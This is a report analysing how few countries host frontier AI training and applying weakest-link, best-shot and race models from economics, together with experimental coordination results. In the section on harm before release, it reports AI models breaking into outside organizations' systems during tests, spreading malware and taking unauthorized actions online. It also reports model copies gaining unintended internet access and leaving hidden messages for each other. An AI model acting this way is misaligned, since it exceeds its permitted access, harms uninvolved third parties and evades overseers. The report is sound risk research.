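# How few jurisdictions can host frontier AI training, and what that means for weakest-link risk

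## What frontier training needs and what it means to host it

Frontier training means training an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It takes place in very large data centers, and few countries have the chips, electricity, money and specialists to run one. A country with such a data center on its territory is a host. The number of hosts matters for safety because some of the harms researchers fear from advanced AI would cross borders. For example, a model could escape its developer's control or help criminals break into computers anywhere in the world. Careful training in one country therefore gives its citizens little protection against careless training in another.

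### Inside a training run

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing, at its Stargate site in Texas. It was OpenAI's largest training run at the time, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That many GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

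A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. In each step, groups of chips process separate parts of a large batch of data. Each group calculates a gradient, the direction in which to shift every parameter so that the model performs slightly better. The groups must then pool their gradients before they can update the parameters and begin the next step.

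In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, and training adjusts its parameters based on its errors. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software or people score the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists both stages as part of the work behind the release, along with alignment, or training a model to stay within what people intend.

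The chips have to sit close together on a fast network because of the pooling. In Meta's system, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary step takes about 20 seconds. Compared with two chips in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones of a building and 30 times as long between neighboring buildings. Meta therefore keeps the chips that exchange data most urgently inside one building, and only the pooling of gradients runs between buildings. Household internet is far too slow for the standard method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the largest model that could pool its gradients within ten minutes would have 600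 million parameters; one of Meta's has two trillion. This limit doesn't apply to dedicated fiber between distant sites, and reinforcement learning is easier to split up than pre-training. But in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI predicts that companies will prefer single large campuses for as long as they can find the power for them, because a run over several sites is harder to engineer and can fail in more places.

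Even on one campus, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. If every chip has to stop while the system restarts, the restart takes up to 10 of those 18 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for useful work. Meta's engineers changed the design so that only the group of chips containing the fault drops out while the others carry on, and useful time rose to 80 percent. Other faults are harder to notice. In an earlier job on about 32,000 chips, a defective machine corrupted 32 parameters out of two trillion, and finding the source of such errors took the engineers from several hours to several days. Hardly anyone can learn to handle these failures without access to a cluster of that size, so the few people who know how mostly work for the companies that already train frontier models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the use of so many chips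 "a real engineering challenge and marvel" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

### Compute, power and money

Compute means the computing work that AI requires, or the capacity to do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. To compare capacity across different chips, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia.

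Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. Its computers could draw 824 megawatts, four times as much as in December 2025 and close to the average use of the city of San Diego (about 800 megawatts). The campus had cost about $31.2 billion. These estimates come largely from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five.

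A run the size of Astra's would use only part of the Abilene campus, which has eight buildings of about 103 megawatts each. Epoch AI assumes that the first building held some 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so 100,000 chips would need roughly two buildings, 206 megawatts and $7.8 billion of construction and equipment.

A developer that rents its chips pays for the time it uses them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates the cost by dividing the FLOP in a run by the number that one chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The calculation has to use the speed chips reach in a real run, which is only a fraction of their peak. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny. If each chip has a peak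 of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, works at a quarter of that, and costs $2 an hour, a run of that size takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. With 100,000 chips, it takes 47 days.

That price covers only the final run. Before it, developers also use compute to run experiments, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took roughly a tenth of this. A country that rents out a cluster for 47 days may therefore host the final run of a famous model without hosting any of the research behind it.

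Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks, places different demands on a data center than training does. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains that large-scale training needs synchronized work, while inference needs quick responses. One request occupies far fewer chips than a training run, so a company can spread inference over many sites of moderate size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. A country may therefore have many AI chips but host no frontier training. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a large site used for inference this year could train a model next year if its internal network is fast enough.

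### Five roles, and who fills them

The host supplies land, permits and usually a connection to the power grid. The operator runs the data center or sells cloud services from it. The developer trains the model and decides on its safety measures. A chip supplier provides the processors, and a financier pays for construction or for the developer's bills.

At Abilene, the host is the United States and the developer is OpenAI. The operator's role is split between Crusoe, a data center company that built the campus, and Oracle, a cloud company that owns the chips, which Nvidia supplied. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*, OpenAI has said that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the computers. The financiers include Nvidia, which put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company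 and a partner in the wider Stargate project. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) gave the project's planned cost as $500 billion. Developers normally rent their hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and that Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data center that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI.

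OpenAI made the safety decisions in this arrangement. Its staff judged that Astra's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold, slowed the release to add tests, and set the public version to refuse advanced cyberattack tasks. Oracle, Crusoe and Nvidia could have withheld machines or buildings, but they did not design the tests.

American companies fill most of the roles at Abilene, but these roles can be spread across several countries. Suppose a US developer rents 100,000 chips for three months at a site in Brazil run by a US cloud company. Nvidia designed the chips in California, a factory in Taiwan made them, and their memory came from South Korea. A Japanese investor paid for much of the building.

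Brazil can inspect this site, refuse it permits or cut off its electricity. The United States can give orders to both the developer and the operator, and its export controls gave it a say in whether the chips could go to Brazil. Taiwan and South Korea could have blocked the chips or the memory before delivery, but they have much less influence over installed equipment, apart from their control of spare parts. Japan has the least influence, limited to whatever conditions it can place on its investor. Five governments therefore have some say in one training run, although the people who choose which dangerous abilities to test for, and when to stop, may all work in an office in San Francisco.

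### Territory and nationality

When a government claims authority over a data center, it usually appeals to one of two principles of international law described in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil, as well as conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on its soil. A state that hosts a data center can therefore almost always claim jurisdiction over it. The state is also well placed to enforce that claim, because a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide and impossible to move quickly.

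Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. This gives the operator's home state a legal ground for authority over a data center on foreign soil, and the developer's home state a legal ground for authority over the training itself. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data on request, whichever country they store it in.

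Several governments can hold such claims over one site at once, and a claim may have no effect. Richardson and colleagues write that the result depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states. In the Brazilian case, the US government might order the cloud company to cut off a customer that the Brazilian government wanted it to serve. The company would then have to disobey one of them, while its headquarters and most of its assets are in the United States and the machines are in Brazil. Such conflicts could arise in many places, because US companies operate many of the large data centers outside the United States.

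### The sea wall

A weakest-link problem is one in which the least careful participant sets the level of safety for everybody. For example, suppose a sea wall protects a low-lying coast, and each section of the wall has a different owner. Most owners build three meters high and one builds four, but another, who is short of money or doubts the forecasts, stops at a meter and a half. When the sea rises by two meters, water comes over the low section and floods everyone, including the owner of the four-meter section. Raising the low section by half a meter or so would have prevented this, while adding another meter to the high sections would have made no difference. Economists model this as a shared good whose level equals the smallest contribution.

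In frontier AI, a link is a decision-maker whose failure to take care could by itself cause harm across borders. The obvious question is how many links there are. Counting owners is enough in the coastal example, but for the training run in Brazil one could count hosts, operators, developers, or governments with the power to stop the work, and each count would measure something different.

It is also unclear whether a new host country adds a link. If a foreign developer opens a data center there and applies its usual safeguards, there is another site to protect and another place where the safeguards could fail, but nobody new is deciding how strict they should be. That changes if the host country demands weaker safeguards or later takes over the data center. Whether it can do either depends on the contract and the law.

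Having few host jurisdictions could make cooperation easier, because their governments can all meet and inspect each other's safeguards. But those governments may also be rivals who suspect each other of using every meeting to gain an advantage, in which case the small number helps only a little.

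## The weakest-link model and how far frontier AI fits it

The sea wall follows the minimum rule, or weakest-link rule, one of three rules that the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out in 1983 for combining separate efforts into a shared good. Under the sum rule, only the total effort counts, so one person's extra work can make up for another's idleness. Under the maximum rule, only the largest effort counts, and economists call the result a best-shot good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defenses. The strength of a single wall might depend on the builders' combined work, while the safety of a city with several walls might depend only on the highest.

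Having few AI developers is an advantage if the outcome depends on the weakest effort among them, because another developer can lower that minimum but cannot raise it. It is a disadvantage if the outcome depends on the best effort, since another developer might improve on it.

### Many equilibria and little free-riding

Suppose two developers would each lose $100 million in an accident. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 100 percent, and the lower of the two levels sets the risk for both. The chance of an accident is the square of the shortfall from full care, so it is 36 percent at 40 percent care and 16 percent at 60 percent care. Full care costs developer A $20 million and developer B $80 million, and partial care costs proportionally less. If each could count on the other to match it, A would choose 90 percent and B would choose 60 percent.

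Now suppose both are at 40 percent. If A alone goes up to 50, it pays $2 million more and the risk doesn't change, because B is still at 40. If A goes down to 30, it saves $2 million, but the chance of an accident rises to 49 percent, which costs it $13 million on average. The same cut would save B $8 million and also cost it $13 million on average. Neither can do better by changing only its own level, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true at every other shared level up to 60 percent, beyond which B would save more by cutting back than it would lose from the added risk.

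Each of these equilibria is worse for both developers than the ones above it, so careless habits can last even when everybody would prefer better ones. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best equilibrium, but *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) notes that laboratory experiments have not supported this. In Varian's version of the game, players reach the best equilibrium if one moves first and the other can see the choice.

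A public standard of care can also help, because each developer then knows what to expect of the other. Varian considers a legal rule under which anyone who falls below the standard pays for the other side's losses. Making one developer compensate the other for every accident would work less well. A developer that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, and under the minimum rule safety requires care from both.

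The minimum rule removes much of the temptation to free-ride. In Varian's model, the participant who gets the most benefit per dollar of effort does all the work under the sum rule. Under the minimum rule, B can't leave the work to A, because if B does nothing the level is zero whatever A spends. When all participants have the same costs and benefits, Varian finds that the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size.

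The number of participants matters once they differ. The one with the least to gain from care, relative to the burden of taking it, sets the upper limit on care for the rest, and any newcomer may be that one. Varian concludes that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more participants join. A count of countries or companies is therefore a rough proxy for how reluctant the least willing one is, which is harder to measure.

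More careful participants can sometimes pay for the reluctant one to improve. If A and B both raised their care from 60 to 75 percent, the chance of an accident would fall from 16 percent to about 6 percent. A would be $6.75 million better off and B, with its higher costs, $2.25 million worse off. If A paid B $3 million, both would be better off. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) likewise places the efficient level between the most the reluctant party would choose and the most the keener party would choose.

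### When extra care still counts for something

A pure minimum is an extreme case. Cornes and Hartley also study "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions matter most but high ones still matter a little. Their formula for the shared level is

G = (b₁g₁^ρ + b₂g₂^ρ + ... + bₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where each g is a contribution, each b is its weight, and ρ controls how far high contributions can make up for low ones. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Take contributions of 1 and 4, with weights of one half and ρ = −1. The shared level is 1.6. Raising the 1 to 2 lifts the level to about 2.7, while raising the 4 to 5 lifts it only to about 1.7.

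With ρ below zero, this softer rule has a single equilibrium under fairly general conditions, while the pure minimum has a range of them. As the softer rule approaches the pure minimum, its equilibrium usually doesn't approach the best of that range. Under a pure minimum, two developers stuck at 40 percent care might persuade each other to raise it to 60, and neither would then want to leave. Under the softer rule, if they started from the single equilibrium and agreed to take more care, they would drift back unless somebody changed the costs or the rewards.

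### Putting numbers on several links

For accidents there is a more direct way to combine risks. Let p₁ be the chance that the first link causes a disaster in a given year, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. If the links fail independently, the chance that none of them does is the product of their separate chances of success, so

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for frontier AI, so the numbers here only illustrate how risks combine. Two links, each with a 1 percent yearly risk, give a total yearly risk of 2.0 percent. Adding a third link at 5 percent raises the total to 6.9 percent. Reducing the third link's risk to 1 percent would lower the total to 3.0 percent, while eliminating the risk from the other two links instead would lower it only to 5.0 percent. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 6.9 percent compounds to about 51 percent,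 and one of 3.0 percent to about 26 percent.

The least careful link largely determines this result, but the number of links also matters. Ten links that each have a 1 percent chance of an accident give a combined chance of 9.6 percent, whereas under a pure minimum ten equally careful links would be as safe as one. Even a careful developer can have an accident, and every additional developer adds another chance of one.

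The formula also makes the strong assumption that links fail independently. If the two 1 percent links failed only in years when the 5 percent link also failed, the chance of at least one disaster would be 5.0 percent instead of 6.9, but several disasters at once would be far more likely. Two links at 1 percent would both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years if they were independent, but once in 100 years if they always failed together. If an emergency team can handle one accident but not two, links that fail together could be worse despite the lower total.

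AI developers do share causes of failure. In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies' systems during a hacking test run by an outside contractor, Irregular. An error had left the model with internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same security problems had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. One of those developers was Anthropic, whose *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces its first three cases to Irregular's test environment.

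For this type of accident, the contractor was also a link. Suppose each of three developers carries a 1 percent yearly risk, half of it from a shared contractor whose mistakes affect all three at once. The combined risk of an accident is then about 2.0 percent a year, instead of about 3.0 percent if the developers' risks were separate. Fixing the contractor's procedures would lower it to about 1.5 percent, even if no developer changed its own.

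### Moving a run and adding a run

Suppose the world's developers carry out ten frontier training runs a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total annual risk is 2.0 percent. If three of the runs move to a new host country and the developers take all their safeguards with them, the total stays at 2.0 percent. If the new host's weaker security or looser rules double the risk of those three runs to 0.4 percent each, the total rises to 2.6 percent.

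Suppose instead that the ten original runs stay where they are, and the new host's data center makes three extra runs possible, again at 0.4 percent each. The total is 3.2 percent. Even if the extra runs were as safe as the old ones, at 0.2 percent each, the total would be 2.6 percent, the same as for moving three runs to a place that doubles their risk. A new host can therefore raise the total risk even if it isn't lax.

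The calculation should include training runs because training can go wrong before anyone tests or releases the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June 2026 in which copies of a model got internet access that the company had not meant to give them. The copies also found a way to leave messages for each other.

Decision-makers belong in the weakest-link model because they set the risk of each run, and usually of many runs at once. If one developer carries out ten runs, a flaw in its methods can recur in all ten, and a single policy change can remove it from all of them. A data center affects the risk only through the runs it hosts and the decisions made about them, and a new one may lower the risk if local security is better than at home. A map of data centers, including the new sites in the Gulf, doesn't show the runs, who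 controls them, or how secure each site is.

### The race model

The calculations so far treat each developer's risk as fixed, but a developer may take less care because it has more rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

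A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters in winning the race compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now faces an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when se/µ = 1/n. In equilibrium, therefore, s = µ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).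 If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Their own | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
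| 0.5 | Their own | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, since each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But the risk can fall when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, it is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

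Lower enmity helps in every row too, and between two teams it can eliminate the danger. Enmity here is close to what international relations scholars call a concern with relative gains. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects, shared technology and agreement on common aims. They consider merging teams the most useful way to reduce their number.

More information can improve or reduce safety, depending on what it reveals. In Varian's game, it helps if participants can see how much care others take. Racing teams, however, are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, and so can't tell how close their rivals are. An ideal inspection would therefore reveal a developer's safeguards but hide its progress. This is hard to arrange because many safety tests measure what a model can do.

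In this model a reckless team does harm only if it wins, so it isn't strictly a weakest-link model. But it gives a reason why the separate risks in the reliability formula may rise together. If four developers each carry a 1 percent risk, the total risk is 3.9 percent. If the fourth developer's arrival makes all of them hurry, and each one's risk rises to 1.5 percent, the total is 5.9 percent.

The model is crude in other ways. It has a single race, while real developers release one model after another and can learn from each other's accidents. It also assumes that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and that no government or court can punish a careless team. So the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more believable, but these are effects of the number of developers, not the number of host jurisdictions. Two rival companies in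 San Francisco count as two teams, while a company that trains in both Texas and Brazil counts as one team.

### Harm that starts before release

The weakest-link argument is much stronger if a model can cause harm abroad while it is still inside the developer's systems. This happened several times in 2026, on a small scale. If a model could do harm only after its release, other countries could get some protection by banning it or requiring tests before their citizens used it.

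In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) describes the more capable model as an internal prototype it never intended to release. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found six in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organizations, three in all. Anthropic was at first able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It reported a fourth incident in September. The models in its four cases included an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the case that worried Anthropic most, malicious software that a model had published online ran on 15 outside systems. In August, Meta disclosed a similar intrusion by one of its models, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*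 (2026).

The victims had not bought these models or agreed to the tests, and their own governments would have had no reason to review them. Hugging Face would have been no safer if every developer except OpenAI had been perfect. Rare failures also matter when there are many attempts. Six of the 141,006 sessions failed, or about one in 23,500, although the failures were not independent, since four of the six hit the same organization in the same exercise.

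Testers can also be links. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Britain was therefore a link during the test, even though it didn't host the model's training.

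None of these incidents was a disaster. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and stopped it. Anthropic found that its models had stuck to the exercises they were given and had not tried to hide what they did, and it believes the behavior in these incidents is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are good evidence that a model can cause harm outside the company developing it before release, but weak evidence about how severe that harm could be. They also give little support for measuring risk by the number of countries that train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so the same accidents could have happened if only the United States trained such models.

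### Stolen models

Someone who steals a finished model's weights (its parameters) needs chips only to run the model, not to train it, and the developer's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply. A theft can therefore create a new decision-maker in a country that has no frontier data center.

Theft fits the minimum rule better than accidents do, because a thief can choose its target. If two developers have equally capable models, a spy agency will try the one with weaker security, and the other's stronger security protects only itself. Varian's analysis of attackers suggests that the difficulty of preventing this depends on whether the defender or the attacker gets more value for its effort. If the defender does, moderate defenses are enough to make the attacker give up, but if the attacker does, the defender has to spend up to its limit and the attacks continue anyway.

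In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting weights, designed by the American research institute RAND. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers who work for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to the company's internal systems. But in an August risk report, Anthropic had described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards and written that no frontier developer met that standard.

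If that is right, even the careful developers are not yet careful enough for this threat, and singling out one weak link would be misleading. The location of computers also matters more here than it does for accidents, because each site that stores a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, even if no training happens there.

### What one careful developer can do for everyone

Much of what protects people from a careless developer can come from somebody else, because one company's work can benefit everyone. When OpenAI's models found unknown flaws in another company's software, OpenAI reported them to that company, and a repair can protect all its customers. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to start its own review two days later. Anthropic then published the full record of its most serious case so that others could study it.

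Using the models for defense can work the same way. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which it considered too good at hacking for general release, to a small group of trusted organizations that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Fortune (2026). If they find and repair flaws in software that billions of people use, those people become harder to attack, including by a model from the least careful developer.

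Under the best-shot rule, having more developers helps. If each has a 20 percent chance of discovering a reliable way to keep models under control, two developers have a 36 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and five have a 67 percent chance. Not everyone has to pay for the work, either. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, discusses "privileged" states, which are rich enough and benefit enough to supply a shared good alone. The United States, for example, might fund safety research for its own benefit and also protect Brazil.

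Nothing guarantees that anyone supplies enough. In Varian's best-shot case, the one contributor weighs only its own benefit, so it does too little. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives a developer or a government a reason to keep that work secret. They also warn that great powers acting alone may speed up the race between them.

A second difficulty is that the best contributor's work helps only if people use it. A better training method doesn't make a developer safer if that developer ignores it, so adopting training methods is still a weakest-link problem. But potential victims install software repairs themselves, so they don't need the careless developer's cooperation. The best-shot objection is therefore much stronger for defenses than for safety research.

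Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can help both defenders and attackers. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted analysis took hours rather than the usual days. One developer's release had provided a defensive tool that anyone could use. Attackers can download such models too, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own prototype soon.

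### Harms that add up

Other harms follow the sum rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, among them scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. A fraud that one model makes possible usually hurts a limited number of people. If ten developers' models each enable 1,000 frauds a month, halving one developer's share reduces the total from 10,000 to 9,500, and eliminating the worst developer's share would still leave 9,000. Popular services matter most for these harms because they have the most users, while a careless developer with few users matters little.

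This holds only as long as criminals don't switch services. If one company blocks a swindler who can move to a more permissive service of similar quality, its effort mostly relocates the fraud, and the most permissive service again limits what the others can achieve. How much fraud moves depends on whether the permissive service is good enough and easy to find.

Most serious risks probably mix these rules. Suppose the three developers have a 1, 1 and 5 percent chance per year of causing a dangerous incident, and a shared defense stops half of these incidents before they become disasters. The yearly risk of disaster falls from 6.9 to 3.4 percent, almost as much as it would if the third developer became as careful as the others. With both improvements it is 1.5 percent. Such a defense is plausible against a computer intrusion, since the victim can notice the attack, shut it out and repair the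 damage. It is harder to imagine against a new disease that somebody designs with a model's help. A vaccine could take months to develop and distribute, and meanwhile a single developer's carelessness could kill people in every country.

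## Laboratory experiments on small and large groups

Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best equilibrium under the minimum rule. Economists have tested this on volunteers who play for money, and the result depends mostly on group size. Pairs usually reach it, but groups of six or more hardly ever do unless they start small and grow slowly or can refuse to deal with careless members.

In an early test, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play two-player contribution games under each of the three rules. Theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when one player moved after the other, but when both chose at the same time, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

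### The minimum-effort game

Most later work uses a game from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort or care. The experimenter announces the lowest number in the group and pays each player

pay = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (player's own number)

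The same group then plays again, usually for about ten rounds.

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. If one player drops to 1 while the rest stay at 7, the lowest number is 1, so that player earns $0.70 and the others earn only $0.10 each. Dropping costs that player $0.60 and each of the others $1.20, so nobody gains by dropping while the others stay at 7. But a player who expects somebody else to pick 1 should pick 1 too, because $0.70 is better than $0.10.

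Large groups have trouble because small doubts about each player add up. Suppose for simplicity that the other players pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 then pays $1.30 if all of them pick 7 and $0.10 if any of them doesn't, while picking 1 always pays $0.70. So 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others pick it is above one half. In a pair, a player only has to think the other is slightly more likely than not to pick 7. In a group of four whose members choose independently, each of the others has to be at least 79 percent likely to pick 7, and in a group of fifteen, 95 percent.

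Van Huyck and colleagues recruited seven groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University, who could not talk to each other. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. First choices varied widely, but after the third round the lowest choice in every group was always 1. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students were choosing 1.

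Some of the groups then played a version in which a high number cost nothing. In the first round 84 percent of the students picked 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did, so they understood what was good for the group. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 percent were picking 1 within five rounds. If AI developers behaved the same way, a government could make them more careful by paying for the extra care, but the improvement might last only as long as the payments.

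Finally, the experimenters split some of the same students into pairs. When partners stayed together, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7, even though their members had just failed in a large group. When partners changed every round, Crawford reports no clear trend. Two players therefore do well when they expect to keep dealing with each other, as companies in the same industry and most governments do.

### Where coordination starts to fail

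*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several experiments with versions of this game. The table gives the lowest number in each group's fifth round.

| Players | Groups | Lowest number was 7 | Was 2 to 6 | Was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
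| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Groups of four also do badly. In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) tested 78 groups in Copenhagen, and only seven reached the best outcome. Their game was harder than the original because high numbers cost somewhat more relative to their benefit. They wanted to check an earlier finding by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart, in which five of six groups succeeded when they played 90 rounds for small sums, compared with one of six when they played 10 rounds for larger sums. In Copenhagen, groups did about equally badly over 10 rounds and over 50, and raising the stakes fivefold made no difference.

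The decline isn't inevitable. In a later experiment with groups of eight, three of the eight groups that played the ordinary game held 7 for a dozen rounds. But the largest drop in the table is between two players and three, where the success rate falls from 86 to 18 percent. On this evidence, adding a third independent decision-maker harms coordination far more than adding a ninth, because groups of eight usually fail anyway.

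What these experiments imply for frontier AI depends on who the players are. If the US and Chinese governments each controlled how carefully their own developers trained models, there would be two players, and the experiments would be encouraging. If each developer chooses for itself, the United States alone has at least four players (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta).

### Talking and setting an example

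One obvious remedy is to let people talk. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) describes an experiment in which one player read out a prepared speech after the second round, urging the others to coordinate. The speech worked in pairs but not in groups of ten. In other studies, communication had good results in very small groups and mixed results in somewhat larger ones. These findings are a reason to expect more from talks between two governments than from a conference of twenty.

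Cartwright and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which one member of a group of four chose first and the others saw that choice before making theirs. Some groups did well, but in most the lowest number stayed low. It made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or the experimenters had picked one at random. Cartwright and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the leaders rather than the followers.

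Varian's theory predicts that a visible first move solves the problem between two developers. With four players it can't solve it completely, because each follower sees what the leader did but still has to guess what the other two followers will do. A developer that publishes strict safeguards before its rivals may reassure them about itself, but they would still have reason to doubt one another.

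### Growing a group slowly

Many large organizations coordinate well, and Weber suspected that this is because they began small. He tested the idea with groups that started with two players and grew to twelve, nearly always by one person at a time. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round before they joined. In three sessions, they waited in another room without knowing the earlier results.

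In all five comparison groups, which started with twelve players, the lowest number picked fell to 1. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three still had a lowest number of 7 when they reached twelve players, one had 5, one had 3, and the other four fell to 1. All three groups with uninformed newcomers were at 1 by the time they had eight players. No single person was responsible, since most newcomers picked a number below 7 in their first round.

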